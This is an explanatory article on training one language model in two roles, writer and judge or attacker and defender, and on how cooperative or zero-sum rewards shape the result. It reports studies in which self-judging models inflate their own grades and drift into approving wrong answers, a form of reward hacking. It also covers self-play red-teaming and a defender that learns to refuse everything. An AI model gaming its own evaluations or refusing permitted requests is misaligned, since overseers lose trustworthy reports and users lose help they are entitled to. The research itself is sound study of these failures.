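# Adversarial and cooperative rewards between two roles played by one model

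## Two roles, one model and the rewards between them

Researchers often train one language model in two roles, each with its own instructions and reward. The model may write solutions and judge them, attack and defend, or set problems and solve them. This is attractive because the second role supplies feedback that would otherwise have to come from people or another model. But because the same model plays both roles, they may agree with each other while both are wrong. One common remedy is to give the roles opposing rewards, so that one gains what the other loses.

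*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) builds a loop of the first type for instruction following. The model receives a request with several requirements, for example three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", and writes a handful of candidate answers. The same model, under a different prompt, then replies yes or no to whether each answer meets each requirement. In the simplest scoring rule, an answer that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3. A training step makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The model is also trained as a judge, earning a reward when its yes or no matches a label. The labels come partly from a fixed set of known cases and partly from the model's own confident votes on recent answers.

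The instruction that switches the model from writing to judging is a *role prompt*. Only this prompt separates the two roles here, because the same parameters compute both. With such *shared weights*, an update for one role also changes the other, sometimes for the better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to check its own solutions made it about as good at producing solutions as ordinary training on solving problems did. The alternatives are two separate networks, or one frozen network with a small set of trainable parameters for each role (an *adapter*, usually LoRA). Which of these setups works best has to be tested.

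*Self-play* is training in which a model's opponent or partner is the model itself, a copy of it or an earlier version. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one set of weights plays both sides of a game such as tic-tac-toe, and the role prompt specifies which side it is playing. Each time the model improves in one role, it therefore faces a stronger opponent in the other.

### From a score to an update

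Most of these systems learn by some version of the *policy gradient*. The recipe has four steps: sample some responses, score them, subtract a baseline from each score, and adjust the weights so that responses above the baseline become more likely and responses below it less likely. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ for the reward and $b$ for the baseline. The average update then points along

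$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second factor is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more probable. The first factor, $R - b$, is the *advantage*. Its sign determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and its magnitude scales the step.

In the standard case, subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the expected update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being evaluated. Han and Hu (2026) explain why in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so any change in the weights that raises some of them must lower others. As a result, the second factor in the update, the gradient of the response's log-probability, averages to exactly zero over the model's own responses, and multiplying it by a constant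 baseline still gives an average of zero. A well-chosen baseline also reduces the noise in the update.

A popular baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls leave-one-out. Suppose the model writes four answers and the judge gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0. For an accepted answer, the other three average 1/3, so its advantage is 2/3. For a rejected answer, the others average 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3. The widely used method GRPO does nearly the same thing, comparing each response with the mean of its group. If the judge accepts all four answers, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. A judge that approves everything therefore stops the generator from learning, as well as inflating its score.

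With two roles the update has two terms, one for each role's output:

$$A_1\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid s_1, \text{role } 1) \;+\; A_2\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid s_2, \text{role } 2).$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two roles' inputs, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are their advantages. Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each role because moving first may make it easier to earn a high reward. Both terms update the same parameters $\theta$.

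### Cooperative, mixed and zero-sum rewards

How the two terms affect each other depends on how the rewards relate. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) varies this relation without changing the rest of the game. Two players negotiate how to divide a pool of objects. Each has private values for the objects, and both get nothing if their final claims are incompatible. If player 1 collects $X$ points and player 2 collects $Y$, player 1 receives $X + \lambda Y$ and player 2 receives $Y + \lambda X$, where $\lambda$ determines what kind of game they are playing.

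A miniature version with one hat and one book shows the effect. Each player claims one of the two items. The hat is worth 7 to player 1 and 6 to player 2, and the book is worth 3 to player 1 and 4 to player 2. In each table below, player 1 chooses the row, and player 1's reward is listed first.

With $\lambda = 1$ the reward is *cooperative*: both roles gain from the same outcome.

| | Player 2 claims hat | Player 2 claims book |
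|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims hat** | 0, 0 | 11, 11 |
| **Player 1 claims book** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |

With $\lambda = 0$, each player is rewarded only for its own points. The reward is *mixed* (general-sum, in game theory) because both players gain from a deal but benefit most from different ones.

| | Player 2 claims hat | Player 2 claims book |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims hat** | 0, 0 | 7, 4 |
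| **Player 1 claims book** | 3, 6 | 0, 0 |

With $\lambda = -1$ the reward is *zero-sum*: one role's gain is exactly the other's loss.

| | Player 2 claims hat | Player 2 claims book |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims hat** | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| **Player 1 claims book** | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the last table, each player does better by claiming the hat, whatever the other does, so both claim it and they reach no deal. Under a zero-sum reward, wasting the pool leaves neither player worse off relative to the other.

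The loop of writer and judge can use the same three designs. In a cooperative design, the judge gets the same reward as the writer, so both gain when the judge accepts a solution. In a zero-sum design, the judge gains a point whenever the writer loses one. An *outside check* must then decide who won, because if the judge's own verdict decided it, the judge would do best by rejecting everything. An outside check is a judgement of the outcome that does not come from the model in training, such as the result of running a program or the verdict of a separate classifier. A mixed design rewards the writer for acceptance and the judge for verdicts that agree with the outside check, so their interests coincide when a solution is correct and conflict when it is wrong.

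### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

In game theory, a *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium need not be the best result available. In the cooperative table above, the deal worth 9 to each player is an equilibrium although another deal is worth 11, because a player who switches claims while the other doesn't gets 0.

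For a zero-sum game there is also a measure of distance from equilibrium. Let the matrix $A$ hold the row player's winnings for every pair of actions. Let $p$ list the probabilities with which the row player chooses its actions, and $q$ those of the column player. Then $(Aq)_i$ is what row action $i$ wins on average against $q$, and $(p^\top A)_j$ is what the row player wins on average when the column player always chooses $j$. The *exploitability* of the pair is

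$$\max_i (Aq)_i \;-\; \min_j (p^\top A)_j.$$

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, derive this by adding the row player's and column player's regrets, where a player's regret is what it could gain by switching to its best response. The actual score $p^\top A q$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The sum is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

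Matching pennies is the smallest useful example. Both players show heads or tails; the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the row player shows heads 70% of the time, so $p = (0.7, 0.3)$ and $p^\top A = (0.4, -0.4)$. A column player who notices this can show tails every time, winning 70% of the rounds and losing 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 per round. If the column player shows heads and tails equally often, the row player breaks even on average despite this bias. The exploitability of this pair of strategies is still $0 - (-0.4) = 0.4$.

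If the column player has the same habit, the row player wins 0.16 a round on average and looks stronger, but the pair's exploitability doubles to 0.8. It falls to zero only when both players mix evenly.

This is why a self-play score is a poor measure of strength. Sixteen steps into training, Liu and colleagues' model won 52.3% of its games against a slightly older version of itself, and after 384 steps it won 50.9%. A model could produce these figures whether it had improved a great deal or not at all.

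Published exploitability figures either add the two players' possible gains, as the formula above does, or average them. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the sum NashConv and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the average. The first pair of penny players scores 0.2 when the gains are averaged.

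No one can write out $A$ for a language model, because its possible actions are all the texts it could produce. Researchers instead estimate exploitability by training an opponent against the frozen model or by testing the model against a *held-out opponent*, one that took no part in training. Safety researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response. These estimates can be too low, because a best response is the best of all possible strategies and a trained opponent covers only the strategies its training found.

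### Accommodation and blind spots

When one model both writes and judges, there are two different reasons its measured reward can rise without its work improving.

In *accommodation*, the two roles raise their rewards by making each other's job easier instead of doing the task better. Dash and colleagues call the mechanism gradient coupling. With a fixed outside judge, a writer can raise its score only by producing answers that the judge already rates highly. When the two roles share weights, the same update can also raise the score by making the judge more lenient, and the objective does not favor the first route over the second. In their loop without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can grade, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. They interpret this as a drift towards a judge that approves almost everything. A judge can drift this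 way even if it could recognize the mistakes at the start.

A *blind spot* is a class of errors that a role neither recognises nor deliberately exploits. Dash and colleagues list it separately, as correlated priors. The judge starts with the same biases as the writer, so it may be most overconfident about the answers the writer produces most easily. One of their comparisons comes close to isolating this cause. They used the untrained starting model as a fixed judge, so its verdicts could not soften during training. After 200 steps the writer scored 73.83%, almost the same as at the start, whereas a stronger external judge, GPT-OSS-20B, brought it to 82.41%. Shared blind spots would explain the lack of progress, but so would a weak judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

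*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides more direct evidence. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and then trained to prefer the accepted ones. The share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct stayed near 0.20. This rise did not require accommodation, in which the judge becomes more lenient. On a subset of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before the training round and 89% of those from after it, so the new errors were harder for it to detect. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the new errors than of the old ones, so the weakness was not specific to one model.

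What a model can recognise depends on the role prompt as well as on the weights. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 0.719 to 0.012. The weights already contained the knowledge needed to reject those answers, but the ordinary judging role did not use it. A blind spot like this comes from the role, and a different procedure can sometimes remove it without new training.

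Freezing a copy of the judge is a fairly easy way to distinguish the two failures. If the old judge rejects what the new one lets through, the judge has become more lenient, which points to accommodation. The problem is recognition if the old judge lets it through as well. Both failures can occur in the same run.

Opposed rewards directly address the first failure, accommodation, because a judge rewarded for catching the writer's errors loses reward when it is lenient. It is much less clear whether they also address the second, the blind spots that the two roles share because they come from the same model. A policy gradient can strengthen only responses that the model samples, so a judge that never rejects a certain kind of error never gets the reward for rejecting it. If the judge occasionally rejects that kind of error, even by luck, training can reinforce the rejection.

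## How cooperating roles come to accommodate each other

Suppose a writer and a judge each earn one point whenever the judge accepts an answer, and 60% of the writer's answers are correct. A strict judge accepts only the correct ones, so each role earns 0.6 points per answer on average. If the judge instead accepts everything, each role earns 1 point per answer. The answers are the same, and the extra 0.4 comes entirely from accepting the wrong ones.

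Ordinary policy-gradient training is enough to turn the first judge into the second. Suppose the judge rejects nine of ten wrong answers and accepts one by mistake. The mistaken "yes" earns a reward of 1 and each "no" earns 0, so the average reward is 0.1. The "yes" therefore has an advantage of 0.9, and each "no" has an advantage of −0.1. The update makes "yes" more likely on similar answers, and the next batch contains more mistaken acceptances to reinforce. Nothing in the reward counteracts this, because a "no" never scores higher than a "yes".

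Leniency also weakens the writer's training. If a share $c$ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the wrong ones, each role earns on average

$$c + (1 - c)\,a.$$

A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns $a$ on average, where $a$ is the fraction of wrong answers the judge accepts. The difference, $1 - a$, is 1 if the judge rejects every wrong answer, 0.1 if it accepts 90% of them, and 0 if it accepts them all.

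At the outset, the formula rewards an increase in correct answers more than an equal increase in leniency. With $c = 0.6$ and $a = 0$, one more percentage point of correct answers adds 0.01 to the reward, while one more point of leniency adds only 0.004. But getting better at mathematics takes many separate improvements, whereas becoming more inclined to say yes is a single change that raises the reward on every question at once.

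Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer questions and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward on a summarization task rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. When an external score was the reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

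In a third condition, the model still graded itself, but the grade did not affect its reward. Its grades on summarization exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they did affect the reward, so more than half of the inflation occurred without the incentive. Inflation was also much smaller on tasks with clear right and wrong answers, such as classifying film reviews, where it was about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on single-digit arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a lenient judge does not always ruin the writer's accuracy.

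### When only the writer earns the reward

Few designers would reward a judge for accepting the writer's output. In the instruction-following loop of Dash and colleagues, the judge earns its reward by matching labels, and only the writer benefits from acceptance. But because the two roles share weights, the judge can still become more lenient.

The cleanest measurement of this comes from image generation. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied models that both generate and interpret images, so they can score how well an image fits its prompt. They trained one such model, Scale-RAE, with two kinds of judge. One stayed frozen at the model's starting weights, and the other shared the weights being trained. Neither judge received a reward, and no gradient passed through the score, so the shared judge could change only as a side effect of updates to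 the image generator.

When the judge shared weights with the image generator, it got worse at telling good images from bad during training. Chen and Pan measured this by having the judge rank a fixed set of good and bad images for the same prompts throughout training. A frozen judge's AUC, the probability that it ranks a good image above a bad one, stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630, where 0.5 is guessing. On GenEval, an automated test of whether images match their prompts, the model lost 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. Sharing weights therefore added 1.8 points to the loss, but most of the loss occurred even when the judge could not become more lenient, because the generator found images that the frozen judge overrated. Nobody has shown that the same proportions hold for text.

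Dash and colleagues used three additions to keep a shared judge from drifting. They started from Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, and used a stronger model to turn each request into a checklist in advance.

The simplest addition is repeated voting, so that one careless "yes" alone doesn't earn the writer a reward. The judge answers each checklist question several times, and a requirement counts as met only if at least 75% of the votes are yes, which means all three out of three or six out of eight.

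The second addition is training the judge on labeled examples. The *gold* examples are a fixed set with known verdicts, which give "yes" a meaning that doesn't depend on the writer's current answers. The *replay* examples are recent answers labeled by the judge's own votes. An answer with at least 75% yes votes is labeled yes, one with at most 37.5% is labeled no, and training excludes the rest. Replay exposes the judge to the writer's current mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake the judge confidently approves, because that mistake is added to the replay examples as a yes.

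The third addition is a penalty on saying yes. When an answer has failed at least one requirement, the penalty makes the judge less likely to say yes to the items in it that received a yes vote. This counters the drift towards approval, but it also discourages correct yes votes. If an answer has its three bullet points and mentions Paris but also uses the forbidden word "travel", the penalty applies to all the yes votes it received, including the two that were right. This would explain why a smaller penalty worked better.

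| Training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.89% |
| Shared judge, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 100 | 74.77% |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 100 | 75.56% |
| Gold and replay examples, 3 votes | 100 | 76.27% |
| Gold and replay examples, 8 votes | 100 | 77.02% |
| Separate judge (GPT-OSS-20B) | 500 | 84.20% |

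The safeguards turned a large loss into a small gain on IFEval, from 73.89% to 74.77%, or about five of its 541 prompts. The stabilized runs stopped after 100 steps, however, while the collapse to 55.1% took 400. The scores therefore show that a stabilized judge can improve the writer, but not that it would remain stable for four times as long. All of the stabilized runs also needed gold labels from outside the loop.

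### When agreement stands in for truth

Some designs drop the judge and reward the model for agreeing with itself. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. A *proposer* writes a problem, and a *solver* with the same weights answers it four times. The most common answer is treated as correct, and each solver response that matches it earns a reward of 1. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the four answers agree, and 0 if the problem is so easy that all four match or so hard that all four differ.

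Letting the proposer supply the answer was considered and rejected. Both roles come from the same pretrained model, so the proposer's answer is no more reliable than the solver's, and if the two answers match, both roles may just have made the same error.

Majority voting has the same weakness, because it strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, and training samples three answers at a time. In 43% of the groups, two answers are wrong and one is right, so the update favors the wrong answer. In 29%, two are right and one is wrong, so the update favors the right one. In the other 28%, all three agree and there is no update. On balance the wrong answer gains, which makes it more likely to win the next vote. If the model were right 60% of the time, the right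 answer would gain instead.

One of their published samples shows such an error. Asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, the solver calculated the division as about 3.69, dropped the decimals and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If the solver drops the decimals every time, all four answers agree on 235 and nothing in the loop can correct it.

A 3-billion-parameter model nonetheless improved, with accuracy rising from 79.1% to 94.8% on multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A control that rewarded the solver only for correctly formatting its answers reached 82.6% and 55.3%, so formatting accounts for most of the algebra gain but little of the multiplication gain. Training the proposer mattered less than one might expect, since the scores were still 93.4% and 56.3% with a proposer that never updated. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they take each run's best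 test score over 100 steps.

For programming problems, the proposer also writes test cases, and the solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes. Accuracy rose from 32% to 39.1%. Running the program provides an outside check, but the proposer still supplies the expected outputs, so the solver gets full credit for matching one that is wrong.

A hundred training steps may be too few to reveal a collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that majority-vote training often helps early and then collapses, and that larger sets of problems make collapse more likely. An earlier study it cites found training stable on up to 128 problems and unreliable from 512. The paper's explanation also accounts for why leniency is so easy to learn. A parameter specific to one problem receives only that problem's reward signal, whereas a parameter that moves all answers in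 the same way, such as toward a preferred value or format, receives the signal from every problem. Removing this shared direction from the model's output eliminated the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

A trained judge can help here if its training is balanced. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote rewards dropped to about 0.4 late in training, but stayed near 0.8 when the model also learned to verify its answers. A shared judge can also learn to reject everything rather than accept everything, as one did in *CoVerRL* (2026) when trained on majority-vote labels. Final accuracy fell from around 0.45 to nearly zero. The accepted examples all looked alike while the rejected ones varied, so the judge had learned much more about rejecting. Using equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples and changing the training algorithm prevented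 this.

### Filtering the tasks or grounding the reward

Outside evidence can come in through the reward, by grading answers against the truth, or through the training data, by removing bad problems before the model answers them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately.

In their loop, one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles under different prompts. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. A *grounded* solver earns 1 for matching the real output. An *intrinsic* solver gives 16 answers, and the reward for each is the share of the 16 that agree with it. The proposer earns more when the solver fails, so the two roles are already partly opposed. A filter runs every proposed program twice and admits it to training only if it finishes with the same output both times.

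They repeated the experiment in a tiny made-up language in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number. The table gives accuracy after training, as a range where they tried more than one reward for the proposer.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Python (0.14 before training) | Made-up language (0.53 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
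| Off | Real output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

In Python, every run without the filter collapsed, including those with a grounded reward. With the filter, a solver that never saw a correct answer did almost as well as one graded against correct answers. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data prevents collapse and that improving the reward does not.

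That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the filter is also an outside check. It runs the program, which guarantees that the question has a definite answer, though it doesn't test whether the solver is right. Many unfiltered programs had no definite answer because their output depended on random ordering or on how Python displays decimals. Grading against the real output is useless when that output changes from one run to the next. Second, this problem cannot arise in the made-up language, where the grounded solver stayed near its starting accuracy without any filter while the intrinsic solver fell well below it. Grounding the reward prevents collapse when questions have definite answers, although it did not produce improvement in these runs.

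All of the unfiltered runs still failed when the proposer's reward opposed the solver's. Rewarding a proposer for the solver's failures does not favor fair problems over meaningless ones, and without the filter nothing excludes the meaningless ones.

Pu and colleagues also report that, with an intrinsic solver and no filter, the Python runs collapsed faster when the proposer had access to the real outputs. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver reaches a false consensus more quickly. As a general rule, that explanation would fit the rest of their data poorly, because the filter also restricts training to clean programs, and agreement stayed close to the truth with the filter. In the made-up language, the order was reversed, with a final accuracy of 0.38 for the informed proposer and 0.18 for the uninformed one.

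The filter has to be strict. When it let through 5% of the programs that failed the check, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training problems widened from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% got through, but it was 0.004 at 40%. The gap on the training problems was therefore a much earlier warning than test accuracy.

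### What a judge gains from sharing

Occasional outside evidence can be enough, depending on how bad the judge is. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) replaced a systematically faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker every tenth step mostly repaired the damage where the faulty one had only stalled training. Where the faulty checker had caused collapse, this only slowed the decline, and preventing collapse required the perfect checker every second step.

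Chen and Pan let the judge share the writer's changing weights for the first 250 steps and then froze it. After that, external scorers rated only one image in 16, chosen from those that a copy of the judge still sharing the writer's weights overrated most relative to the frozen judge. On two benchmarks and with two generators, the resulting models beat models trained on external scores for every image. The model's own judge could score partly noised versions of an image, which the external scorers could not, so it could add information once something else kept its scores accurate.

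For text, the best case for cooperation is *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained one 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Test cases determined both rewards. The writer received 1 if its program passed every test. The judge scored each program between 0 and 1 and received a reward only for scores within 0.2 of the correct value. Without that cutoff, the judge learned to give every program a safe 0.5.

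Even when both rewards were tied to the truth, the roles could make each other's job easier. If the judge trained on pairs of wrong programs, the writer could drift into submitting blank ones, which the judge then correctly marked as failures for full reward. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program, so that a blank submission no longer gave the judge easy reward by itself.

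With these precautions, sharing weights helped the writer. The comparison model used eight attempts per problem to write programs, while the joint model used four to write and four to judge. The joint model still solved more problems on the first attempt, by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on another benchmark, CodeContests. The writer's reward never included the judge's verdicts, so learning to judge could affect the model's writing only through the shared weights.

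## What a zero-sum reward rules out and what it leaves open

When the writer and the judge both earned a point for every accepted answer, a judge that began accepting everything raised both rewards by 0.4 points per answer. Suppose instead that the writer gains 1 point and the judge loses 1 point for each wrong answer the judge accepts, and that correct answers earn neither role anything. A judge that accepts everything then raises the writer's reward by 0.4 points per answer and lowers its own by 0.4. This gives the judge no incentive to be lenient, and the writer can't make up the judge's loss without giving up its own gain.

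The argument holds for any pair of roles. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be their rewards for one exchange, and suppose that $R_1 + R_2 = 0$ whatever happens. Their average rewards then also sum to zero, both before and after any change in how the two roles behave, so

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[R_1] + \Delta \mathbb{E}[R_2] = 0.$$

Under a zero-sum reward, one role can gain only what the other loses, so the two roles cannot both increase their rewards by accommodating each other. This holds throughout training, whether or not the roles are near an equilibrium, and it also holds when the rewards sum to a constant other than zero.

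However, the argument concerns only the rewards, and a role can still increase its reward without doing better work. If a safety classifier overlooks harmful answers written in Latin, a defender can exploit that mistake without the attacker's help, raising its own reward and lowering the attacker's. The argument also requires the two rewards to cancel in every outcome, which is harder to arrange than it looks.

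### Bonuses outside the contest

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender responds, and a separate classifier labels the result. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful responses, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

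Further terms then enter the rewards. Each role earns a format bonus $F$ for separating its private reasoning from its public answer. The attacker also earns a faithfulness bonus $V$ if a harmful request is still harmful after rewriting, or a harmless one still harmless. The opposed parts cancel in the total, which leaves

$$R_A + R_D = F_A + F_D + V_A.$$

Each term is positive when the role meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. If each is worth one point, the total ranges from −3 to 3, so the reward is mixed.

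A format bonus of this kind is fairly safe because each role earns it through its own output alone. A bonus causes trouble when earning it makes the other role's job easier, as the faithfulness bonus could. The classifier may mistake a well-disguised harmful request for a harmless one and withhold the bonus, while a blunt request earns the bonus but is easy for the defender to refuse.

An invented game shows how large a shared bonus has to be before it matters. The attacker sends either a disguised request or a blunt one, and the defender responds either carefully or quickly. The attacker's reward is listed first.

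| | Careful response | Quick response |
|---|---|---|
| **Disguised request** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Blunt request** | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

A disguised request beats a quick response and breaks even against a careful one, while a blunt request always loses. The attacker therefore disguises its requests, and the defender responds carefully. A designer who wants to encourage short, tidy exchanges might then give both roles 3 points whenever a blunt request meets a quick response.

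| | Careful response | Quick response |
|---|---|---|
| **Disguised request** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Blunt request** | −1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Disguise and care still form an equilibrium, with a reward of 0 for each role. But a blunt request and a quick response now form another, with rewards of 2 and 4. Both roles gain by making each other's job easier, even though the attacker loses every exchange.

With a bonus of $b$, this truce earns the attacker $b - 1$ points. Both roles prefer it to 0 points once $b$ exceeds 1. But the truce is unstable if the bonus is below 2, because the attacker can earn more (1 point) by going back to disguise. Designers can reduce the danger by keeping shared bonuses small relative to what the roles win and lose in the contest.

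A common penalty also gives the roles a shared interest. Many training runs penalize the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually its own starting version. This *KL penalty* grows as the model's chosen words become more probable than they were under the reference. Self-RedTeam multiplies the sum of the log-probability differences by 0.01, so a 200-word answer in which every word had become 10% more likely would have its reward lowered by about 0.19 points (treating each word as one token). The penalty applies to both roles, so each can raise its reward by staying close to the starting model, whoever wins. The penalty is meant to stop the model's language from degenerating, but it means the two roles' full rewards no longer sum to zero.

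Draws can have the same effect. If a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the total is always zero. But if a draw earns each player 0.5, two evenly matched players average 0 from decisive games and 0.5 from draws, so both do better by not trying to win. A game called zero-sum may therefore not be zero-sum, and the way to check is to add up the payoffs for each outcome. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which tests copies of one model on one-shot games, includes several "zero-sum hybrids" whose total payoff varies with the outcome. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that safety training isn't a zero-sum game and defines the attacker's and defender's rewards separately.

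### A guarantee that holds at equilibrium

A strong theorem holds for the contest without the bonuses. In the idealized game of Liu and colleagues, a reward model scores each prompt-response pair −1 if the response is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. By their Theorem 1, the defender's response to every possible prompt scores at least 0 at a Nash equilibrium, so the reward model counts it as safe.

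The proof is short. Suppose the equilibrium defender $D^*$ gave an unsafe response to even one prompt. An attacker $A^0$ that sent only this prompt would bring the average score down to −1. At equilibrium, the attacker $A^*$ has no better strategy available, so it must already be achieving −1. But the defender could then switch to $D^0$, which refuses everything and never scores below 0. Writing $V$ for the average score,

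$$V(A^*, D^*) \;\le\; V(A^0, D^*) = -1 \;<\; 0 \;\le\; V(A^*, D^0).$$

The defender would gain by switching, so the pair was not an equilibrium after all.

The first step of the proof requires opposed rewards, because only an attacker that gains from unsafe responses would switch to the prompt that elicits one. The last step assumes that a refusal earns zero because it counts as a safe but low-quality response. The proof would also work under the weaker assumption that a refusal scores higher than an unsafe response. It would fail if the reward model penalized unhelpfulness as harshly as harm.

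The theorem covers prompts that nobody has tried, but only because an attacker at equilibrium would find any prompt that worked. A real attacker learns only from the prompts it happens to sample. Liu and colleagues note in their appendix that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one, and their own results fall short of it. During training, the defender almost always responded harmlessly to its own attacker, but the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still responded harmfully to 49% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised requests.

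Liu and colleagues treat the bonuses as constraints. Both roles must follow the format, the attacker must remain able to write harmless requests, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Within these constraints the payoff is zero-sum again. The bonuses serve as penalties for violating the constraints, and they approximate the constraints more closely as the penalties grow. Liu and colleagues conclude that the theorem carries over unchanged.

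That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. A repaired proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely. That defender would have to do the hard part of the task, which is telling the two apart even when the attacker has disguised them.

A second gap is that the proof assigns each prompt one fixed response, whereas language models usually sample their responses. For sampled responses, the argument guarantees only that the average score is at least 0. Suppose a prompt draws an excellent response, worth 1, nine times in ten and an unsafe one, worth -1, the tenth time, for an average of 0.8. An attacker that already has prompts holding the average to 0.5 gains nothing by sending this one, so the occasional unsafe response can survive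 at equilibrium. Capping the score of safe responses at 0 would close this gap, because good responses could no longer offset unsafe ones, but it would also remove the reward for being helpful.

### The defender that refuses everything

Training can also end at the fallback used in the proof. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyze multi-turn conversations in which the defender receives −1 if the conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and the attacker receives the opposite. They assume that a conversation of only refusals causes no harm.

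A defender that always refuses then scores 0 against every attacker. No defender can score higher, so refusing everything is an optimal strategy. It is also half of a Nash equilibrium, because the attacker gets 0 whatever it sends and neither player can gain by changing strategy. This pair has zero exploitability, even though the defender never helps anyone. La Malfa and colleagues present the result as extending one in *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) to longer conversations.

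A defender that answers harmless requests and never causes harm also scores 0, the same as one that always refuses. Something outside the safety game therefore has to determine which one training produces, and the reference model is one candidate. Earlier work showed that when many equilibria have the same value, self-play with a penalty for deviating from a reference strategy converges to the equilibrium closest to that strategy. If the reference strategy gives every action equal probability, the result is the most random equilibrium.

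Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested whether a designer could use this effect to choose the equilibrium in small games whose equilibria are all known. All the equilibria did equally well against an optimal opponent, to within 0.0001, so the choice affected results only against weaker opponents. By analogy, a helpful starting model might steer safety training towards a helpful equilibrium. But these games are much simpler than conversations, and relying on the starting model to select among equilibria that score equally well is a weak safeguard.

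Including helpfulness in the objective is more direct. La Malfa and colleagues propose giving safety strict priority by considering only defenders that never cause harm, then choosing the one that is most helpful on the harmless requests it handles worst.

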